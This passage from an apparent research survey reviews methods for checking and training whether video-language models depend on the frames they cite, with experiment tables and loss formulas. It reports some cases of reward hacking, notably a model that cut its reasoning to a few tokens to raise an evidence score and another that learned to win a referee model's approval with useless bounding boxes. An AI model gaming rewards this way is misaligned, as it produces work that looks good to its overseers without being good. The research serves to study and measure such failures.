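For models that re-watch parts of the video, the team treats all the re-watched segments as the model's citation and reruns the whole search after each deletion. VideoZoomer answered 64.3% of the questions correctly, although its citations rarely hit the clip that holds the only evidence. It may have re-watched long stretches that contained the clip but were counted as misses, or it may have seen enough of the clip to answer before zooming in.

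Shu and colleagues also asked people to rate how well each model's cited intervals matched the part of the video that showed its answer. Across six models, the ratings and ReGAP gave almost the same ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. They present this as support for their score, but the ratings measure plausibility, so the agreement also suggests that some of the differences in ReGAP come from how well the models place their citations.

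In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) ran a similar test on cited regions within frames. They trained open models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to write their reasoning in steps, each with a time span and a box around an object. They then blacked out either the boxes a model had cited or, as a control, boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong, averaged over five models for the cited boxes and two for the tracked objects.

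| | Cited evidence blacked out | Control |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA, cited objects in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, the answers clearly depended more on the cited boxes than on the control boxes. On NExT-QA there was hardly any difference, although the cited boxes were plausible. About 60% of the cited boxes matched an object detector's box for the named object, compared with less than 20% of random boxes.

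The difference is partly due to redundancy. A NExT-QA citation covered about two of the 16 frames, but the named objects were visible in 14 of them on average. Blacking out those objects in every frame had a much larger effect. After the masking, the models cited the blacked-out box again in only 14–17% of steps and usually moved to another box on the same frame, which also suggests that they found the same content elsewhere.

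The NExT-QA percentages are low partly because of the answer format. The models judged each of the five options separately, and four of the five were wrong, so most correct answers were rejections. Blacking out a box rarely changes a rejection. When the models had accepted the right option, blacking out the objects in every frame changed 18.0% of their answers, compared with 7.6% for the control.

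A positive result does not show that the written reasoning made the model use the evidence. On CLEVRER, answers from models that generated no reasoning also depended on the annotated evidence. In both this study and the one by Shu and colleagues, the models generated new reasoning after each edit. Keeping the original reasoning while removing the cited frames would separate the frames' effect on the answer from their effect on the reasoning.

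### Changing the timestamp

Researchers can test whether the citation itself matters by changing it and leaving the video unchanged. For questions on which the models had cited the wrong part of the video, Shu and colleagues replaced the timestamp in the reasoning with the correct one and let the model continue from there. For models that re-watch segments, they changed which segment the model saw.

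Video-Thinker's accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, about two of the 128 questions, so its answers barely depended on the timestamps it wrote. A model the team trained on questions that could not be answered without the evidence gained 22.6 points.

The re-watching model Video-o3 gained only 3.4 points, which is more surprising because the edit gave it a closer view of the right moment as well as a different timestamp. The team's own re-watching model gained 21.4 points. A written citation can therefore strongly influence an answer, but it has almost no effect in some models trained to cite evidence.

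### Correct answers that an agent's search does not support

Agents record every search and every fetched clip, which makes it easier to see what evidence was available. *VideoSEAL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks this record in two ways. Temporal groundedness requires at least one fetched segment to have an IoU of 0.05 or more with the annotated moment. Semantic groundedness requires a language-model judge to find that the search results support the answer.

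For each check, they calculate the share of correct answers that fail it:

unsupported rate = (correct answers that fail the check) / (all correct answers)

The IoU threshold is low, but it can still give misleading results. A 400-second segment that contains a 20-second annotated moment just passes, while a 2-second clip within a 60-second moment fails.

The team applied both checks to two agents, VideoAgent and DrVideo, on the long videos of LVBench. As searches grew longer, temporal groundedness rose and then levelled off, while semantic groundedness kept falling. Qiu and colleagues argue that a long, cluttered record leads an agent to commit to a plausible answer without enough evidence. But agents probably also search longer on harder questions, which could also produce this pattern. Testing the same questions with shorter and longer search limits would help separate the two explanations.

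The semantic check is more informative when an answer fails it than when it passes. If nothing the agent found supports a correct answer, the agent presumably guessed or used general knowledge, unless the judge made a mistake. But an answer can pass even if the agent ignored the supporting evidence it found.

Qiu and colleagues address this by splitting the agent in two. A planner searches for clips, and a separate model, the inspector, checks whether they are sufficient. Only the inspector can give the answer, and it receives only the question and the fetched evidence. Other frames therefore cannot influence it directly, although it can still guess from the question.

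### Replaying an agent with destroyed frames

*Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (AlHamidi, Khanbayov et al., 2026) tests whether an agent's answer depends on the frames it fetched. Its method, CARVE, needs no annotations or access to the model's internals. The paper applies CARVE to an open agent in which a planner chooses what to fetch, Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes the fetched frames in text, and the planner answers from the descriptions.

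CARVE keeps the original answer and the list of fetched frames fixed, then reruns the agent's last two steps, describing the frames and answering, under two conditions. In the intact condition, the agent sees the same frames unchanged. In the destroyed condition, the frames first go through phase randomisation, which treats an image as a sum of wave patterns and keeps the strength of each pattern but scrambles its position, so shapes disappear. The number, timing and size of the frames stay the same.

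Let k be the number of replays in each condition. The score for a question is:

score = (share of destroyed replays that change the answer) − (share of intact replays that change it)

Suppose the agent originally chose the hose in the garden video. If it switches to another option in two of three destroyed replays and one of three intact ones, the score is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

The team ran the whole test three times on 1,258 LVBench questions, with three replays per condition in each run. On average, the answer changed in 63.9% of replays with destroyed frames and 34.6% of replays with intact frames, a difference of 29.3 points. Results were very similar across the three runs, so on average the agent's answers depended on the content of the fetched frames.

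Without the intact replays, the 63.9% would make the effect look much larger than it is. In those replays, the agent described and read the same frames again, and about a third of its answers changed. When the team reran only the final answering step on the same text, 17.7% of answers changed.

However, this comparison lacks a matched control like the one in Jin and colleagues' audit, because both conditions use the fetched frames. Descriptions of scrambled images could confuse the agent and change its answer even if the original frames had little effect on it. Destroying one fetched clip at a time would show whether some clips matter more than others.

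### Why one question's score is unreliable

Each replay either changes the answer or doesn't, so chance has a large effect when there are only a few. If the true probabilities of a change are p_D for destroyed frames and p_I for intact ones, and the replays are independent, then:

variance of the score = [p_D(1 − p_D) + p_I(1 − p_I)] / k

With the average rates and three replays, the standard deviation is:

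√[(0.639 × 0.361 + 0.346 × 0.654) / 3] ≈ 0.39

This standard deviation is larger than the average effect of 0.29. For a question with exactly the average rates, the formula gives a score of zero or below about 35% of the time, even though destroying the frames makes a change more likely. Ten replays per condition would reduce the standard deviation to 0.21, and about 46 would reduce it to 0.1.

These figures apply to a question with average rates. The deviation is smaller for questions whose answers nearly always or almost never change. The scores from any two of the three runs had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59, so they contain some information about individual questions that is consistent across runs. But only about a fifth of the questions with negative scores in either of two runs had negative scores in both. The average over more than a thousand questions is stable because the chance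 errors mostly cancel out.

### Scores and the annotated moment

The fetched frames overlapped the annotated moment for 41.6% of the questions. For 293 of the 568 correct answers, none of the fetched frames overlapped it. The table shows the replay results for each group.

| Original answer | Intact replays that changed it | Destroyed replays that changed it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with overlap | 21.5% | 66.8% | 0.45 |
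| Correct, no overlap | 28.1% | 60.6% | 0.33 |
| Wrong, with overlap | 42.0% | 61.2% | 0.19 |
| Wrong, no overlap | 42.4% | 66.6% | 0.24 |

The score poorly predicts whether the agent found the annotated moment. A question with overlap has a higher score than one without only 53.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For wrong answers, the average score was slightly lower with overlap than without.

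The score could still measure dependence, because an agent can fetch the annotated moment and ignore it, or answer from other frames. Correct answers without overlap had an average score of 0.33, which suggests that many of them depended on frames outside the annotation. Correct answers also scored higher than incorrect ones largely because they were more stable when the frames were intact. Destroying the frames did not change them much more often.

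### Using the score to send questions to another model

AlHamidi and colleagues also used the score to decide which answers to reconsider. If the score was zero or negative, they gave the question and the saved evidence to a second answering model. They did this for 538 of the 1,258 questions, which raised accuracy from 45.5% to 48.7%. The second model corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 57 correct answers to wrong ones.

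Much of the gain seems to come from the second model and not from the choice of questions. Sending it 538 questions picked at random raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.3 points when CARVE picked them. For 95% of the random selections, the gain was between 1.0 and 3.4 points, a range that includes CARVE's gain. On Video-MME, the same rule raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

More replays made the scores more precise but made the rule for sending questions to a second model less useful. With three replays per condition, 372 questions scored exactly zero, and they accounted for 27 of the 41 net corrections. With ten replays, 180 of these questions scored above zero, so they no longer went to the second model, and the gain in accuracy shrank. A low score therefore doesn't reliably identify an answer that another model can correct.

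## Training models on evidence scores

Researchers can also train a model to raise its evidence score. This is a hard test of the score, because training strengthens any behaviour that raises it, including behaviour the researchers did not mean to measure. For example, a model could raise its evidence drop by learning to lose confidence whenever it sees black frames.

Jin and colleagues tested this with a loss function based on the two drops from their audit, one for masked event frames and one for the matched control.

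### The loss function

Training starts from a base model and keeps a frozen copy of it for comparison. Let r(x) be the log-probability of the annotated interval under the model in training minus its log-probability under the frozen copy, summed over the answer's tokens. As in the audit, x_E is the video with the event edited, x_O is the video with equally many other frames edited, and d_O is the control drop per token. Each kind of edit contributes three terms:

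evidence margin = softplus(−β [r(x) − r(x_E)])

control contrast = softplus(−β [r(x_O) − r(x_E)])

control bound = max(0, d_O of the trained model − 1.25 × d_O of the base model − 0.10)

The total loss is α times the ordinary supervised loss on the unedited video plus a weighted sum of these terms, with one weight for each kind of edit.

The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), is close to zero when z is very negative and rises steadily when z is positive. The margin term therefore shrinks as editing the event lowers the probability of the annotated answer more than it did in the base model. The contrast term shrinks only if editing the event lowers that probability more than editing other frames does. The bracket in the contrast term is the change in the audit's difference ψ, summed over the answer. At the start of training, the bracket is 0 and the contrast term is log 2, or 0.69. With β at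 0.1 and an 18-token answer, raising ψ by 1.63 nats per token increases the bracket to about 29 and reduces the term to about 0.05.

The bound limits how strongly the model may react to irrelevant edits. If the base model's control drop is −0.06, the penalty starts at 0.025.

### Removing the controls

The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,400 examples from Charades-STA. They used five edits: black frames, frames from another video, pixelation, time shifts and frame shuffling. The table adds the terms one at a time, and α is 0.5 in the last three rows. Γ is the change in dependence on the event.

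| Loss | Accuracy change (points) | Control drop (nats per token) | Γ (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervision only | +9.4 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| With the evidence margin | +6.7 | 1.65 | +0.54 |
| With the margin and the contrast | −3.8 | 0.49 | +2.05 |
| With all three terms | +4.4 | 0.01 | +1.63 |

The model trained with the margin term alone became less confident wherever the video was edited. The published figures imply that its evidence drop was about 2.4 nats per token, compared with about 1.8 for the model trained with all three terms. Without a control, this larger drop would have made the margin-only model look better.

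The contrast corrects most of this, because it gives a model no benefit for reacting equally to every edit. But the model can still react to irrelevant edits as long as it reacts more to the event, and the control drop returned to the base model's level only with the bound. The team also adjusted the weights of the five edits during training, which seems unnecessary with the bound. Equal weights gave a slightly larger accuracy gain (5.4 points) and a higher Γ (+1.99), with a control drop of 0.02.

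### The cost in accuracy

Raising α from 0.25 to 1 increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy gain from about 2 to 7 points but reduced Γ from +2.03 to +1.03. Training on more data eased this trade-off. With 4,800 examples and α at 0.5, accuracy rose by 8.1 points and Γ reached +2.78.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the base model. All five models in the table are open, have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and were trained with α set to 0.5.

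| Base model | Accuracy before | Change (points) | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0% | +4.4 | +1.63 |
| TimeZero | 67.7% | +0.5 | +1.40 |
| Time-R1 | 60.1% | +0.9 | +1.46 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 66.8% | −2.7 | +1.43 |
| TimeLens-8B | 41.7% | +20.9 | +1.36 |

TimeLens-8B's large gain probably has little to do with evidence, because changing only the length of its intervals had already raised its score by more.

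On QVHighlights, a dataset the team did not train on, the loss added nothing to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, while ordinary supervision added 6.8 points. The other models trained with the loss lost 1.5 to 4.0 points. Their dependence on the event carried over, with a Γ of +1.06 to +1.58. Combining the loss with an IoU reward looks more practical. The combination kept the IoU reward's accuracy gain on Charades-STA, came within a point of that gain on QVHighlights, and raised Γ to about +0.9.

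### What the models learned

Masking the event changed the models' answers as well as their probabilities. It reduced the accuracy of the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 52.3% to 8.7%, but masking other frames did not lower accuracy.

Much of this fall came from refusals. In this model's answer format, the interval goes between two tags, and the first token after the opening tag determines whether the model gives a timestamp or refuses. Γ was +0.79 on that token and +0.86 on the tags, but only +0.07 on the timestamps. The model had mainly learned to give an interval only when the event's frames were visible, which is useful but different from using those frames to work out when the event happened. It also showed some dependence on the frames for timing. When the team forced the model to give an interval, masking the event still lowered its score by 15 points more than the control did, relative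 to its base model, compared with 5 points after ordinary supervision.

VideoChat-R1's format fixes the tags in advance, so all of its Γ falls on the timestamps. When the event was masked, the trained version missed it 15 points more often than the original.

A model could also satisfy the loss by checking whether the frames inside the stated interval are intact, regardless of whether they show the right event. To test for this, the team used videos with two annotated events, A and B. They always scored A's interval, and compared the drop from masking A with the drop from masking B. If the model relies on whichever event the query names, masking that event should lower the score more than masking the other. Relative to the base models, the difference between the two drops reversed when the query changed from A to B in 10 of the 11 trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero and Time-R1. In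 VideoChat-R1 it shrank by half to two thirds but did not reverse, so part of what that model learned may be tied to the stated times rather than the event.

The effect of training also depends on the frame sampling method. Training on the same 2,400 examples with 16 frames per video instead of two per second raised Γ by only 0.06 at the audit's frame rate.

### Choosing questions that need the video

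A simpler approach is to keep the reward and change the training questions. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) began *Watch Before You Answer* by measuring how often models answer correctly from the question and options alone. The table shows some of the proprietary models they tested, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

| | Video-MME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
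| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

They conclude that text alone is enough for 40–60% of the questions, but these scores include lucky guesses. Assuming the models guessed at random on every Video-MME question they could not work out, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out about 44% of all the questions and GPT-5 about 31%.

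The team then gave GPT-5-mini the text of 263,071 training questions about videos and images and kept the 69.1% that it got wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with reinforcement learning, using 16 frames per video. In tests with 64 frames, this training raised the model's average score on the three benchmarks from 57.2% to 59.5%. The paper's headline gain of 6.2 points is over the version trained on all the questions, which scored 53.3%.

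That comparison may not isolate the effect of the choice of questions, because the scores for the full dataset come from Video-R1, an earlier model that also had supervised training on written reasoning. Supervised training alone lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MMVU from 62.6% to 55.4%, so the filtering may not explain the whole difference. The gain of 2.3 points over the original model is the safer figure.

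With this method, guessing from the text earns a reward less often. However, a model can still answer from any part of the video, because the method does not reward it for citing the right moment or for depending on that moment.

### Rewarding answers that change with the video

In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for changing its answer when an edit to the video should change it. They edit each training video by flipping it horizontally or playing it backwards. Beforehand, a text model decides from the question and its answer whether the edit should change the answer. For example, a horizontal flip changes which way a car is moving but not its colour.

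The model writes eight answers for each version of the video. Let c be 1 if an answer to the original is correct, and b be 1 if an answer to the edited video changes or stays the same as it should. With c̄ and b̄ as the averages over the eight answers, the rewards, apart from a small one for correct formatting, are:

original video: c + 0.3 c b̄

edited video: 0.5 × (b + 0.3 b c̄)

Questions whose answers should stay the same serve as a control, because a model that changes its answer after every edit loses reward on them. But when the answer should change, any different answer earns the reward, even a wrong one. The team adds a "None of the above" option because the new correct answer may not be among the choices.

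They tested the result on DyBench, their own set of 1,507 video pairs in which both videos have the same question but different answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so simply giving a different answer for each is not enough.

| | DyBench pairs | TimeBlind pairs | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4% | 27.8% | 64.9% |
| Trained on correct answers only | 52.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% |
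| Trained with the edited videos | 58.1% | 36.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 45.5% | 74.3% |

Extra computation does not explain the gain. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 50.2% on DyBench after ordinary training with twice as many answers, compared with 54.8% after training with the new method. This is good evidence that the models became more sensitive to movement and order, but it does not show which frames they used, because the edits change the whole video.

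Du and colleagues also explain why a simpler bonus may fail. Their method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If every correct answer earns 1.3 instead of 1 and every wrong one still earns 0, the normalised rewards are the same. They argue that this cancels much of the bonus in T-GRPO, Video-R1's training method, which gives correct answers extra reward when a model does better with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. In their experiments, however, T-GRPO still reached 54.5% on DyBench with the 8-billion-parameter model, better than training with a reward for correct answers only.

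### Rewarding a drop in likelihood

*Evidence-RL* (2026) applies a reward similar to Jin and colleagues' contrast to still images. It takes an answer that the model has written and measures how much its log-probability falls when the tokens for an object are replaced by an average of their neighbours. It then repeats this for other regions of the same size:

m = tanh((drop for the object − average drop for the other regions) / standard deviation of those drops)

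reward = correctness × ½(1 + tanh(m / 0.20)) + 0.10 m

A correct answer with a margin m of 0.2 receives a reward of about 0.90, and one with a margin of −0.2 receives about 0.10. This reward directly favours dependence on a region and has a matched control. Its weakness is the division by the standard deviation. If removing the object lowers the log-probability by only 0.03, and the other drops average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the margin is tanh(2), or 0.96, even though the answer hardly depends on the object.

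The choice of region affects the score. The average margin was 0.268 for boxes around objects that people had labelled, compared with 0.015 for the box of a random object.

Across nine benchmarks, the training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average by 5.9 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 1.3. The largest difference in the paper is less reliable. Qwen3.5-9B scored 12.6 points higher with this reward than with a reward for correct answers only, but the model trained only on correct answers fell from 66.2% to 36.0% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, so that training run probably went wrong.

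*Evidence-RL* also reports a model exploiting an evidence score. In one variant, the reward was the average margin over all the tokens of the written reasoning. The model learned to raise this average by leaving out words that did not depend on the image, and its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. This variant earned more reward in training than the standard version but improved slightly less on the benchmarks.

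*Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaRO, a method that rewards a video model's reasoning instead of its answer. TaRO shuffles the frames around the annotated start and end of an event and measures how much less likely the model is to produce the same reasoning. Reasoning with a larger drop than the group's average earns a bonus if the predicted interval is accurate enough. TaRO has no matched control, so reasoning that becomes less likely after any shuffle could also earn the bonus.

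After training, all of the model's reasoning on Charades-STA contained timestamps, compared with 8.3% for Time-R1. This difference cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because the model was first trained on captions written in the form "From … to …". On the same benchmark, adding the reward raised accuracy from 61.1% to 63.1% without the caption training, and from 63.9% to 64.8% with it.

The timestamps in the reasoning seem to contribute little to the final interval. When Zheng and colleagues switched off the reasoning, accuracy stayed at 64.8% on Charades-STA and fell only from 69.4% to 67.9% on QVHighlights. So the answer may not depend on the reasoning, even though TaRO rewards reasoning that depends on the right frames.

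### Rewarding good citations

*SER* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model directly for its citations. The model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, names objects in its reasoning and gives each one a box and a timestamp. A second model is given the cited frame, the question and the correct answer, and scores how relevant the boxed region is and how well the box fits. The reward is the product of the two scores.

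Another factor penalises bad timestamps, but it measures their distance from the nearest sampled frame, not from the event. With frames one second apart, it can lower the reward by only about 3%. A citation at the wrong moment therefore loses reward mainly if the referee marks the frame as irrelevant.

The table shows results on V-STAR, a benchmark with questions about what happens, when and where. The first two rows use the same weights for the correctness and format rewards, and the last two use a lower weight for correctness.

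| Evidence reward | Correct answers | Time IoU | Box IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 26.3% | 12.4% |
| Standard | 61.6% | 27.9% | 30.7% |
| Standard, lower weight for correctness | 59.1% | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Doubled, lower weight for correctness | 59.7% | 26.4% | 0.5% |

The evidence reward mostly improved the bounding boxes. When Xia and colleagues doubled the reward, the boxes became almost useless, but the answers were as accurate as before. They attribute the worse boxes to the model learning to get high scores from the referee. The result also shows that the model could answer well without being able to locate objects accurately.

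The referee's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.71, so they are a reasonable guide to plausibility, but they do not measure whether the answer depended on the cited region.

The Visual Evidence Reward in *When Thinking Drifts* has the same limitation. A language model compares the reasoning with a written description of what the video shows, and the reasoning earns a bonus if it refers to that evidence and the answer is correct. In one training example, the reasoning included a person plugging in a hairdryer, which nothing in the description supported, so it earned no bonus. The training raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points across ten benchmarks.

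### Testing with new edits

A model trained on black frames might learn something specific to black frames. Testing it with an edit it did not see in training helps rule this out, but most of these methods were evaluated mainly by accuracy on ordinary inputs.

| Training method | What the reward or loss favours | Matched control | Tests beyond ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked event and masked control | Depending on the event | Other frames in the same video | New edits, and queries about another event |
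| Questions that need the video | Correct answers | None | Questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text |
| Flipped or reversed videos | Depending on movement and order | Questions whose answer should not change | Paired videos, some with a new edit |
| Masked image regions | Depending on an object | Regions of the same size | Blank images, and images that contradict expectations |
| Shuffled event boundaries | Reasoning that depends on the boundaries | None | Answers without reasoning |
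| Referee for boxes and timestamps | Citing relevant regions | None | Accuracy of times and boxes |
| Judge for visual facts | Mentioning correct evidence | None | None in the main results |

Jin and colleagues' models passed one such test clearly. When the team cut the event's frames into patches and scrambled them, five trained models had a Γ of +1.12 to +1.79. Noise and blur had much smaller effects. In a larger test of one model, these effects were still greater than the differences between training runs and grew as the edits became stronger. A weak blur may leave the event recognisable.

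The new edit for Du and colleagues' method joined two actions in the opposite order. The trained models also improved on these videos, although they had practised only with flips and reversals. They improved on TimeBlind too, a benchmark that another group built, which is further evidence that they had not just learned to recognise a reversed video.
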